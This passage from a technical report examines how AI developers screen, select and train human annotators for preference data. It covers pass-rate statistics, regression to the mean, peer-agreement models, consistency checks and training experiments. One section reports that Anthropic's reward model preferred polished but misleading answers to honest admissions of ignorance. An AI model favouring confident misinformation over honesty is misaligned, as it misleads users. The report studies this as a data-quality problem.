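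The share of weaker annotators among those who pass also depends on who applies. Suppose 200 people take the 50-item test, half with a true agreement rate of 70% and half with a rate of 80%. About 104 pass, and 22 of them (21%) are from the weaker group. If 150 of the 200 are weaker, about 74 pass, and 33 of those (45%) are from the weaker group, and so below the standard. The pass rate is then 37%, close to the 35% in *Safe RLHF*. A low pass rate is therefore weak evidence of quality, although this example doesn't estimate the error rate in *Safe RLHF*, which used a different cutoff.

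Longer tests cost more, particularly for projects that pay every test taker. *LLMs as Span Annotators* paid all 230 test takers an average of £9.58 an hour to find its 45 annotators. A developer could save money by giving everyone 50 items, then giving more only to applicants who score near the cutoff.

### Why scores fall after selection

People who pass a test tend to do worse afterwards, even if nothing about them changes. A high score usually reflects both ability and luck, and the luck won't carry over to new items. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

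Its size depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between applicants. Suppose that true agreement rates average 70% and have a standard deviation of 5 points. On a 50-item test, luck adds a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. The share w of the variation that reflects real differences is then:

w = 5² / (5² + 6.4²) ≈ 0.38

The best estimate of an applicant's true rate keeps only this share, w, of their distance from the average. Someone who scored 80% probably has a true rate of about 70 + 0.38 × 10, or 74%. In this example, a little more than a quarter of applicants would reach the 75% cutoff. Those hired would average about 80% on the test but about 74% on later items of the same kind, just below the cutoff. With 200 items, w rises to about 0.71, and those hired would average about 78% on the test and 76% afterwards.

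After hiring, a developer can give all the annotators a fresh set of items and use those scores, rather than their screening scores, as the baseline for later checks. Otherwise, a developer who saw the team's agreement fall from 80% to 74% might conclude that the annotators had become careless or changed their standards.

The same luck makes retakes risky. An applicant with a true agreement rate of 70% has a 22% chance of passing one 50-item test and a 40% chance of passing at least one of two.

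### When the cutoff is close to the ceiling

The calculations so far have treated 80% agreement as attainable, but noise in the gold labels may make it impossible. In OpenAI's summarization project, this noise limited even an ideal annotator to a score somewhere between 73% and 84%. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how often researchers agreed with each other on the InstructGPT test. Their screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and unscreened annotators 77.3%, which they compare with the 73% agreement between researchers in the summarization project. If the InstructGPT researchers also agreed about 73% of the time, a 75% cutoff was close to the best attainable score, or even above it.

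If an ideal annotator's true agreement rate is at the lower limit of 73%, they would pass the 50-item test only 38% of the time. Lengthening the test to 200 items would reduce this to 29%, because a longer test measures the true rate more precisely and that rate is below the cutoff. At the upper limit of 84%, they would pass the 50-item test 95% of the time. In either case, the researchers would do badly, because anyone who agrees with a colleague on 73% of comparisons has only a 38% chance of passing a 50-item test made from that colleague's answers.

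This isn't unusual for preference tasks. Human annotators in *TaP* agreed nearly 80% of the time, and even that is above the 60% to 75% range the paper uses for comparison. Cutoffs of 85% or 90% therefore make sense only if the test items are clearer than ordinary comparisons or the labels combine several people's answers. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* did both by keeping only items on which four researchers agreed. The 31-question test for Llama 2 probably also used clearer items or combined labels, because even an annotator with a true agreement rate of 84% would pass it only 43% of the time.

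A researcher who didn't write the gold labels could take the test before any applicants do. If that researcher scores 74%, a cutoff of 75% is too high, and the developer should lower it or remove the items that researchers disagree on.

### What the tests select for

A passing score can come from careful attention, good reading skills, knowledge of the guidelines, or a taste that happens to match the researchers'. How much each contributes depends on the items. Suppose one researcher labeled 100 comparisons, of which 46 have a clear answer, and tended to prefer the shorter output on the other 54. A careful applicant with no preference about length would match the researcher on the 46 clear items and about half of the others, for a score of about 73. An equally careful applicant who shares the researcher's taste on two-thirds of the 54 would score 46 + 36, or 82. A 75% cutoff would usually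 reject the first applicant and accept the second, even though they differ only in taste.

Attention tests avoid most of this problem by using pairs with a known difference. *DramaGrow* (2026) had five annotators compare machine-written drama and mixed in 30 pairs containing a deliberate manipulation. All five exceeded a 75% threshold fixed in advance. Yet they agreed unanimously on only 54 of the 96 pairs they judged in that round, so attentive people can still disagree often. The threshold is the same as OpenAI's, but the test measures something much narrower.

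Screening can also test reading skill and background knowledge separately. The language test for Llama 2 covered reading and writing. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) required people to answer 7 of 10 background questions about a research paper correctly before judging videos that explained it. The team chose this mark as a compromise between strictness and keeping enough annotators. Someone who fails such a background test may have excellent judgment on other subjects, which a single overall agreement score wouldn't reveal.

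*D2VBench* (2026), a set of everyday dilemmas for testing the values of language models, tested applicants' knowledge of the theory separately from their ability to apply it. Applicants had to score at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test and then label 50 samples with a kappa above 0.75 against the gold standard. (With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.75 means 87.5% agreement, while 75% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5.) An applicant who passes the theory test but fails the labeling probably knows the rules but applies them differently. The applicant could be mistaken, or the guidelines may allow more than one reasonable answer. *D2VBench* also required annotators to have "no obvious value biases", and whoever decides what counts as a bias brings their own values to the selection.

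Asking applicants to explain their choices can help distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* had applicants explain each choice in writing. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking language models, set a pass mark of 0.7 for matching the reference answers, and supervisors read applicants' comments wherever the scores differed. In a test on summaries, comments could show that one applicant missed an invented detail, while another noticed it but thought the other summary's omissions were worse. Both would lose the same point on an automatically scored test, but training is much more likely to help the first applicant.

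## Selecting annotators without researcher answers

Developers can also choose annotators without asking researchers to write gold labels. They can look for indirect signs of skill, such as good writing, compare annotators' answers with one another, or check whether each annotator gives the same answer twice. These checks can catch careless work, and none directly rewards applicants for sharing the researchers' taste. But an annotator can pass all of them and still prefer the worse output.

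### Choosing annotators by their writing

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early chat assistant. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model, which gave two responses at each turn. In most conversations, they chose the more helpful and honest response. In the rest, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

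The team began with US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. It then assessed the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with those who did well. The team hired others through Upwork after a similarly light check. It banned a small number of workers for very poor data but didn't filter anyone by agreement.

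Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations would also judge the responses better. A researcher could easily assess someone's writing by reading a few conversations. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering.

The wisdom of the crowd usually means that errors cancel when many people judge the same thing independently. Here each worker judged only comparisons from their own conversations, so any averaging had to happen when the reward model learned from many similar comparisons. Twenty people who supply 80% of the data contribute about 4% each on average. Even if they all contributed equally and the rest of the data came from a very large number of people, personal quirks would average out only about as well as they would among 31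 equal contributors (1 / (20 × 0.04²) ≈ 31). This would dilute one person's quirks, but not a habit that the workers share.

Selecting good writers helps even if the conjecture is false, because the workers' own messages became training data. How much it improves their choices depends on how strongly writing ability correlates with judgment. Suppose that true agreement rates with researchers have a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier screening example, and that a developer keeps the top fifth of applicants. The top fifth on any normally distributed measure averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If writing had a correlation of 0.3 with agreement (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), the chosen group's agreement rate would be higher than the whole pool's by about 0.3 × 1.4 × 5, or 2 points. Scores on a 50-item test against gold labels would have a correlation of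 about 0.6 with true agreement, for a gain of about 4 points. That is about twice the gain from the writing check, though the comparison favors the gold-label test by treating agreement with researchers as the goal.

### How to read Anthropic's 63%

Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 comparisons from the test set. They agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with the summarization project and InstructGPT. If left and right were equally common answers, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26.

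They also compared both groups with the reward model. As expected, it agreed most often with the crowdworkers, but the largest version also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is some evidence for the wisdom of the crowd, since a model trained on many people's choices can average out some of their individual errors. The gain was small, perhaps because the model learned the workers' choices imperfectly, the researchers' own answers were noisy, or the workers shared habits that averaging couldn't remove.

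The 63% isn't directly comparable with the 73% to 77% from the summarization project, partly because the tasks were different. The source text can settle many disputes about a summary, whereas Anthropic's workers could ask the model for help with almost anything. If the 320 comparisons had the same mix as the dataset they came from, about 100 were from red-teaming, where people had to choose the more harmful response. The summarization team had also trained its annotators, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the selection method alone.

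The items may also have been harder, and agreement in the summarization project was much lower on hard pairs. Bai and colleagues suspected that their 320 comparisons were a poor sample, because the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set. The comparisons may have been difficult for researchers too. If two researchers would have agreed on only 60% of them, even an ideal annotator could agree with one researcher on at most 72%, by the formula given earlier.

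The projects also treated ties differently. The summarization team excluded ties on either side. Anthropic kept a comparison only if the worker had marked more than the weakest preference, which removes close calls on the worker's side but not on the researcher's. If a researcher is indifferent on 30 of 100 such comparisons and agrees with the worker on 75% of the other 70, leaving out the 30 gives an agreement rate of 75%. If the researcher has to guess on those 30, the rate falls to 67.5%, although neither person's judgment has changed.

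The crowdworkers' data did better on another check. Anthropic had earlier published a set of comparisons that tested for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward model chose the intended response on 86% of them, above the average human score of 75% reported by researchers working on Google's Pathways language model. Unfiltered choices had therefore taught the model much of what Anthropic wanted.

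In its three most confident mistakes, the reward model preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. One of these answers, about US presidential elections, gave the wrong number of electors. The crowdworkers had a similar weakness, often preferring responses with broken web links. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful but hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers' weakness may not fully explain the election mistake, because researchers had written that answer by hand and the reward model had learned only from machine-written responses.

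### Agreement with other annotators

A developer can also judge annotators by how often they agree with their peers. The simplest method compares each person with the majority, but this counts a careless annotator's vote as much as a careful one's. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene developed the method for medical records and applied it to five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

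Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara judge the same 100 comparisons, with the left and right outputs shuffled:

| Who disagreed with the other two | Comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 60 |
| Ana | 8 |
| Ben | 8 |
| Cara | 24 |

1. Guess the answers. The majority's choice serves as the first guess for each comparison.
2. Estimate each person's accuracy. Ana and Ben match the majority on 92 comparisons each, and Cara on 76.
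3. Re-estimate the answers, giving more weight to people with higher accuracy. When Cara disagrees with Ana and Ben, the majority now has about a 98% chance of being right. When Ana disagrees with Ben and Cara, the chance is only 76%, because Ana's and Ben's votes cancel and leave Cara's to decide.
4. Re-estimate everyone's accuracy from these probabilities. Ana and Ben fall to 91.3% and Cara to 72.6%.

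Repeating the last two steps changes the estimates less each time, until they settle at about 91% for Ana and Ben and 72% for Cara. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible correct answer, so it can also detect an annotator who favors the output on the left.

At least three people have to judge the same items, because with only two the developer can't tell which of them made a mistake. This makes the method expensive for data like Anthropic's, where each comparison came from a single worker's conversation. The developer would have to pay at least two more people to judge a sample of each worker's comparisons.

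*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) applied the same kind of model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists had looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that the first and third readers missed about 24% and 25% of the true cases, and the second reader about 36%. Estimates based on the majority's opinion were lower, at roughly 15%, 16% and 25%, because a majority vote can't count cases that most of the readers missed. The second reader also had the most false alarms. Walter and Irwig noted that this reader might have been less accurate or used different criteria, but that the other two might also have made the same mistakes.

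Shared mistakes can reverse the ranking of annotators. Suppose that Ana and Ben tend to choose longer outputs, that the longer output was worse on all 24 comparisons where Cara disagreed with both of them, and that the majority was right on the other 76. Cara was then right on all 100 comparisons, while Ana and Ben were right on only 68 each. But their answers are the same as before, so the method still puts Ana and Ben at 91% and Cara at 72%. If a developer dismissed Cara, the most accurate of the three, the average agreement between annotators would rise from 73% to 84%.

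The method fails here because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies as its key assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds that each annotator's behavior must stay constant and depend on an item only through its right answer. Preference comparisons break the latter condition even when annotators share no habits, because some pairs are hard for everyone.

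More votes help only if annotators are right more than half the time. *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on making training data from imperfect labels, gives a limit on the error rate of combined labels that requires annotators to meet this condition on average. A team can meet the condition overall but fail it on one kind of comparison. If a shared habit gives each annotator only a 40% chance of being right on those comparisons, and their choices are otherwise independent, a majority vote of three will be right about 35% of the time and a majority vote of 21 about 17%.

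Later versions of the method can reduce this problem. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) describes models that account for item difficulty, groups of similar workers and correlations between workers' answers. Such a model might treat Ana and Ben as little more than one vote, but choosing between them and Cara would still require other evidence.

A developer can safely use peer agreement to find people who click at random, since their estimated accuracy will be close to 50%. Ranking attentive annotators this way is much riskier. In OpenAI's 2019 project, annotators agreed with each other about Reddit summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers, so most would probably have scored well on peer agreement. At Anthropic, a worker who opened the links in the responses might have disagreed with colleagues for the same reason as Cara.

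### Consistency with oneself

Checking whether people agree with themselves requires neither gold labels nor other annotators. A 2026 analysis of two human feedback datasets recommends doing this before combining anyone's answers, because people often answer questions on which they have no settled preference. The analysis describes four checks:

- repeat an item later
- reword it without changing its meaning
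- show the same two responses in the opposite order
- compare answers to different items that involve the same value

Both datasets contain ratings instead of comparisons. In PRISM (2024), people scored chatbot responses. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. They deliberately included many borderline requests and told people to use their own values.

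In PRISM, the analysts found 44 cases in which someone had rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The analysts judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference. In another 14, they thought people had formed a preference on the spot, for instance by seeing a neutral answer about a celebrity first as balanced and later as evasive. These are the analysts' interpretations, and because they examined only inconsistent ratings, the figures don't show how often people lack a preference.

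Nobody rated the same request twice in PluriHarms, so the analysts compared each person's ratings of similar requests. For three pairs of requests they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0. But people on average rated the first version 15 points higher, so some may have thought the wording made a real difference.

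The analysts also report that 36% of all paired ratings were inconsistent. This figure is misleading because they counted any gap of at least 15 points, even in pairs where they expected one request to seem more harmful. About 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies were gaps in the expected direction.

### What happened when the analysts removed inconsistent annotators

To compare annotators across the whole PluriHarms dataset, the analysts grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or child harm. They then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and theme:

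inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random group of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as among unrelated requests. According to the analysis, removing people with high ratios reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points.

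The detailed results support smaller effects. The analysts repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and used a rating of 50 as the cutoff for harm. When they drew only from the half of annotators with lower ratios, the majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. When they drew only from the other half, it changed on 11. These total 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the published figure probably combines both results. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

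A change in 11% of the verdicts is still substantial, although the choice of requests probably contributed to it. Li and colleagues designed 84% of the requests to fall in the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in ratings can easily change the majority.

The more consistent half also gave higher harm ratings. The analysts concluded that inconsistency was biased toward leniency and wasn't just random noise. But the ratio can penalize annotators for making careful distinctions. Someone who rates five privacy requests at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from innocent to dangerous, and rates five weapons requests the same way, gets a ratio of about 1 for each theme. Someone who gives every privacy request 20 and every weapons request 80, without considering the details, gets a ratio of 0. Li and colleagues chose requests that ranged from benign to harmful, so a careful annotator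 would often have good reason to vary their ratings within a theme.

Demographic information and psychological questionnaires explained little of the variation in these ratios, so a developer couldn't use either to predict who would be inconsistent. The ratios also formed a continuum, with no clear gap between good and bad annotators. The analysis leaves open whether filtering or weighting people by consistency would improve a reward model.

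### What a consistency filter misses

Repeating the same comparison avoids the problem with themes, but it can still favor the wrong people. Someone with an independent 80% chance of choosing the better output each time will repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Someone who always chooses the longer output will repeat every choice, so a cutoff of 80% repeated choices would always accept them and usually reject the first person.

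Small numbers of repeats also make the scores unreliable. The 2026 analysis recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, separated by at least 20 other items so that people can't easily remember their answers. With 20 repeats, the score of a person whose true repeat rate is 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to identify some people who answer at random, but not to rank careful annotators.

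Annotators can also have good reasons to change their answers, such as noticing an invented detail on a second reading. Others may consistently interpret "helpful" in a way the developer didn't intend. As in screening, written explanations can help distinguish these cases. Repeated comparisons can also reveal problems with the items. If most annotators change their answers on the same pair, the two outputs may be too close in quality to rank.

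## Training sessions and feedback in preference-labeling projects

Training tries to change how people judge, whereas screening selects people whose judgments already suit the developer. Between hiring and live work, recruits usually practice on items that the researchers have already answered, see where their answers differ from the researchers' and ask questions. Agreement often rises during this period. Some of the rise may come from learning, and some from the people who agreed least leaving the project.

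### OpenAI's training for summary comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues recruited annotators for their 2020 project through Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. The researchers based the instructions on their early disagreements with a few annotators. The instructions explained Reddit and its slang, worked through a sample comparison, and gave examples of how to interpret a summary before reading the post.

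Recruits then did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. On some items, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. For example, if the set had included the wedding-dress post described earlier, a recruit who chose the fuller summary might have learned that it attributed to the woman doubts she never expressed, and that the researchers minded this more than missing details. The researchers kept recruits who met minimum standards for speed and agreement. They report neither the cutoffs nor how many recruits failed.

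Training continued after live work began. Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room, where they also discussed difficult comparisons with one another. The researchers held office hours and occasionally arranged one-to-one video calls about points of disagreement. They also showed annotators items from a shared pool on which the annotators had disagreed with colleagues, and fired the lowest performers.

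Continued contact with annotators during the project makes the effect of their initial training hard to measure. An annotator who agreed with the researchers in the third month may have learned from the practice set, from a video call or from a colleague in the chat room. The procedures also became stricter as the project went on, so annotators who joined at different times didn't get the same training.

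### PLLuM's calibration phase

*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki et al., 2025) describes a more formal procedure for a family of Polish language models. About 40% of the annotators were researchers and specialists from the project. The others came through a contractor after a test in which applicants rated model answers, corrected flawed ones and justified low ratings. The project received 70 applications and chose people partly for their consistency with gold-standard ratings.

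Everyone, including the project's own staff, then went through calibration. They rated and ranked 100 gold-labeled samples, received individual reports on their answers and discussed errors and unusual cases in group debriefings. Only those whose agreement with the expert labels met a threshold could start live work.

A report on 100 answers can show a habit, such as overrating long responses, that might go unnoticed in feedback on single items. The advantage of immediate feedback is that recruits still remember why they chose an answer. In a group debriefing, staff can also find out that several people misread the same guideline, which probably means it needs rewriting.

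Kocoń and colleagues don't report the threshold, the number of people who failed or how much agreement rose. They also don't say whether the threshold applied to the original 100 answers or to new ones given after the debriefings. If it applied to the original answers, the debriefings couldn't have affected who passed, and the pilot round was effectively another screening test.

### What changes during training

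Some disagreements disappear once annotators know the rules. When OpenAI's annotators scored summaries for accuracy on a seven-point scale, the instructions set a maximum of 5 for any summary that included something not in the post. A recruit who had been giving such summaries a 6 could correct this after reading that one rule. Better rules can also reduce disagreement across a whole group. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, annotators in a pilot study raised questions they couldn't answer from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team refined the instructions over several pilots, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Practice may have contributed if the same people took part in several pilots.

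Some preferences are hard to write down. OpenAI's instructions described balancing the qualities of a good summary as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback", so recruits had to work out the trade-offs from the researchers' choices. They could raise their agreement rate by learning to notice invented details, or by learning that the researchers like short sentences.

Recruits also get used to the website and the rating scale, and may learn to look things up. An experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) suggests that tools can matter a good deal. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of comparisons. For one set they saw only the conversation and the two responses, for another they also had guidelines and notes on what to look for, and for the third they could also use search engines and language models. The guidelines and notes raised the resulting reward model's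 score by 1.1 points, and the full set of tools raised it by 3.2 points. Using the same annotators rules out differences between groups, but practice could explain some of the gain if they labeled the sets in that order.

Finally, some annotators leave because they fail the cutoff, and others quit because the work is dull or the feedback is discouraging. Their departure changes the average agreement rate even if nobody has learned anything.

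### Projects that measured agreement before and after

In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 20 graduate-level annotators rate machine-generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. Before live work, the annotators completed four training rounds, each based on 100 practice videos, and reviewers gave them feedback on their disagreements. Pairs of annotators gave the same score on a five-point scale 32.8% of the time in the first round and 52.9% in the last. The share of scores within one point of each other rose from 76.2% to 92.1%.

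The improvement was uneven. Exact agreement fell from 39.0% to 38.3% between the second and third rounds, then rose by almost 15 points in the fourth. The videos may have differed in difficulty between rounds, so training might not account for the entire rise. These figures also don't correct for chance agreement, which matters if annotators learn to avoid extreme scores. Two people who use all five scores equally often, without watching the videos, will match exactly 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time. If both give a 3 half the time and a 2 or a 4 a quarter of the time each, those figures rise to 37.5% and 87.5%. The final exact agreement was well above 37.5%, so a shift toward middle scores probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the annotators were compared with one another and not with a gold label, so they could have converged on a shared mistake.

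*Reward Lightning* (2026) used a similar method for video comparisons. Annotators judged batches of 200 pairs and discussed their disagreements until the level of agreement stopped changing. The team then measured agreement on 1,000 randomly sampled pairs set aside for quality checks. Fresh pairs are important because annotators can agree on a pair they have just discussed without learning anything that applies to other pairs.

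The most useful figures come from Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*. Seven graduate trainees, most of them in clinical psychology, rated chatbot responses to people seeking mental-health support, for instance on how directive they were. Three experts supplied the gold labels. Each trainee made up to 400 judgments, attended a workshop on the disagreements and then made 400 more on a different set of items:

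| Trainee | Agreement before workshop | Agreement after workshop | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| R2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| R3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| R4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| R5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| R6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| R7 (dropped afterwards) | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

These were ratings rather than preference comparisons, and for six of the 20 attributes the team counted some neighboring scores as a match. But the table includes the person who was dropped, so readers can roughly separate the effects of learning from those of selection.

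### How selection can look like learning

Suppose ten recruits begin training, five with a true agreement rate of 80% and five with 66%. Their average is 73%. If the training teaches them nothing and the weaker five leave, the average rises to 80%. A developer who compared only the two averages would credit the training with a 7-point gain.

The rise has two parts:

stayers after − everyone before = (stayers after − stayers before) + (stayers before − everyone before)

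The average score rose by 5.2 points, from 73.6% for all seven trainees before the workshop to 78.8% after it for the six who stayed. Those six had averaged 74.2% before the workshop, so their own average rose by 4.6 points. The other 0.6 points came from dropping R7.

The average gain of 4.6 points may still overstate what the annotators learned. Badawi and colleagues dropped R7 after seeing the second-round results, so they partly selected people who had done well in that round, some of whom were probably lucky. Including R7 lowers the average gain to 3.8 points. The second set of items may also have been easier, and no comparison group skipped the workshop. The three remaining annotators with the lowest initial scores gained the most, possibly because they had the most to learn, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

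The direction of the error depends on when the developer applies the cutoff. If people have to pass a test before training, those who remain tend to have been lucky on it, and their later scores will understate what they learned. If they have to pass after training, as at OpenAI, their final scores will tend to overstate it.

### A test that trains and selects at once

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) deliberately combined the two. They studied whether online workers became more accurate by arguing about their answers. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence supported the claim that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules weren't obvious. For example, a national official counts as living in her country, but a city official doesn't count as living in her city.

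In early trials, the team gave workers the instructions and one sample problem, and many workers didn't understand the basics. Filtering them by their answers to gold questions didn't fix this, because it didn't teach anyone the rules. The team also tried selecting people who wrote more complex explanations, but this had little effect and greatly reduced the number of workers.

The researchers then used a method called gating. Workers read the instructions in short parts, answered questions on each part and received feedback, then took a six-question quiz. Anyone who scored too low could repeat the training once and was dismissed after failing again. Those who passed also had to answer three simple gold questions correctly to be included in the results.

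Gating makes good use of recruits by giving those who misunderstood a rule another chance before the developer rejects them. But the pass rate is a poor measure of how much they learned. A worker may pass the second quiz because the training helped, because they already knew the rules and had misclicked, or because they remembered the questions, which were repeated in a different order. Quiz scores from new recruits who hadn't seen the training would help separate these explanations.

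The main experiment shows why gains on questions workers have already discussed can be misleading. After discussing their disagreements, workers improved by 16.7 percentage points on those questions. On four new questions, workers who had taken part in discussions averaged 73.9%, compared with 66.7% for workers who hadn't argued about their answers. This difference wasn't statistically significant, though with so few questions the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Workers' reasons for changing their minds suggest that much of the gain on the discussed questions was specific to those questions. In 79% of the coded cases, an argument about the sentence had convinced them, and in 18% they had learned something about the rules.

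### Separating learning from selection

A developer could measure the effect of feedback with a randomized experiment before applying any cutoff:

1. All recruits judge a set of comparisons without feedback.
2. The developer randomly assigns them to two groups. Both groups practice on the same items for the same pay, but only one sees the researchers' choices and reasons.
3. Everyone judges fresh comparisons, including people who would normally fail. Half the recruits in each group get set A at the start and set B at the end, and the others get them in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty can't pass for learning.
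4. The developer counts everyone who left, and at which stage, separately for each group.

The gap between the two groups' final scores is the effect of feedback. Within the feedback group, the gap between the average score of everyone and that of those who pass the cutoff is the effect of selection. The developer should then retest those who pass, as after any screening test.

Counting the annotators who quit matters because feedback can affect who stays. Chen and colleagues cite 2012 experiments in which timely, specific feedback helped crowd workers learn and persevere. If feedback keeps weak recruits who would otherwise quit, more of them will finish in the feedback group, and comparing only those who finished will understate the benefit of feedback. If feedback instead discourages weak recruits and they quit, the comparison could overstate the benefit.

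A third group could receive the written reasons as general rules, without seeing the researchers' choices. If this group did as well as the feedback group, the recruits mainly needed clearer instructions. If the feedback group did better only on trade-offs the rules don't settle, it had probably picked up the researchers' unwritten preferences.

Such an experiment needs more people than many projects hire. Suppose recruits' true agreement rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier examples, and the final test has 100 items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect at the usual significance level, a developer would need about 28 recruits in each of two groups. Adjusting for the initial scores would reduce this number. Psychologists have run randomized experiments on related methods, such as frame-of-reference training, which teaches performance appraisers a common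 standard. None of the preference projects described here assigned feedback at random.

### Did closer work with annotators explain the results of 2020?

Stiennon and colleagues attribute their high agreement with annotators to training and close contact. The change since 2019 was large, although the raw rates are misleading, because the earlier annotators chose among four summaries and the later ones between two. Correcting for chance, on the assumption that people chose each option equally often, gives a fairer comparison:

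| Who was compared | 2019, Reddit summaries | 2020, main measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two researchers | 61% (kappa 0.48) | 73% (kappa 0.46) |
| An annotator and a researcher | 38% (kappa 0.17) | 77% (kappa 0.54) |

Agreement between researchers hardly changed, which is some evidence that the 2020 comparisons weren't simply easier. Agreement between annotators and researchers more than tripled on this scale, and the margins of error are too small to explain the increase. Something about the annotators or their instructions probably changed.

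Training is only one possible explanation for the annotators' agreement with researchers. The 2020 team also hired different people, dropped those who missed its cutoffs and wrote more detailed instructions. It paid by the hour, which gave annotators less reason to rush, though the minimum speed gave them some reason to hurry. Interpreting a summary before reading the post may also have made it harder for annotators to reward copying without thinking about the meaning. Since the researchers don't report agreement rates from before training or how many annotators left, their figures can't show how much each factor contributed.

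The claim is weaker for the quality of the summaries. The 2020 models were much larger, and the team changed the training algorithm. The team also collected comparisons in large batches instead of during training, which gave it time to check the labels before using them. It trained on Reddit posts rather than news articles, partly because simple copying does very well on news. Any of these changes could have improved the summaries or reduced copying, even with the 2019 annotators.

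Annotators' own preferences can't answer the question either, because both their standard and the selection of reference summaries changed between 2019 and 2020. Annotators preferred the 2019 model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human references 96% of the time. For the larger 2020 model trained on human feedback, the figure was only about 70%, or 65% after adjusting for length, even though its summaries were almost certainly better by the researchers' standard.

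A 2020 result shows that the comparisons were valuable. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, beat the reference summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate such summaries beat them 43% of the time. But both models came from the same project, and no model was trained on labels from untrained annotators. Leaving out labels from annotators with lower agreement rates didn't improve the reward model, but those annotators had already passed the training, so this doesn't show how labels from untrained recruits would have affected it.

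A developer could test the effect of training by reusing the 2019 summaries, which would be cheaper than repeating the whole project. The developer would recruit one new group of annotators, train a random half of them as in 2020, and ask everyone to choose between copied and rewritten summaries of the same posts. If only the trained half preferred the rewritten summaries, the training would explain the change in annotators' preferences. If neither half preferred the copied summaries, the difference between the projects more likely came from the recruits or the instructions.

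## What experiments on training performance appraisers found

Since the 1970s, organizational psychologists have run controlled experiments on training people who rate employees' work. In a typical experiment, one group of raters gets training while another spends the same time on something else. Everyone then rates recorded performances that experts have already scored. Training usually brings raters' scores closer to the experts' scores, which is also what developers want from training annotators. But the experts may be wrong, and one experiment improved raters' "accuracy" by teaching them standards that the researcher had partly made up.

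### Four kinds of training

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, sorted the training programs into four kinds:

- Rater error training warns people about common faults in ratings. One is leniency, which means giving scores that are too high. Another is halo, which means letting an overall impression affect every score, so that a likable employee also gets high marks for planning.
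- Performance dimension training explains the separate qualities, or dimensions, that raters will score. Raters study the rating form in advance or help to design it.
- Behavioral observation training teaches people to notice, record and remember what an employee did, for instance by keeping notes.
- Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981, also explains the dimensions, but adds a shared standard for how good a performance must be to earn each score.

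*The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984) describes a frame-of-reference training session of about 90 minutes for students who would rate videos of managers talking to a problem subordinate.

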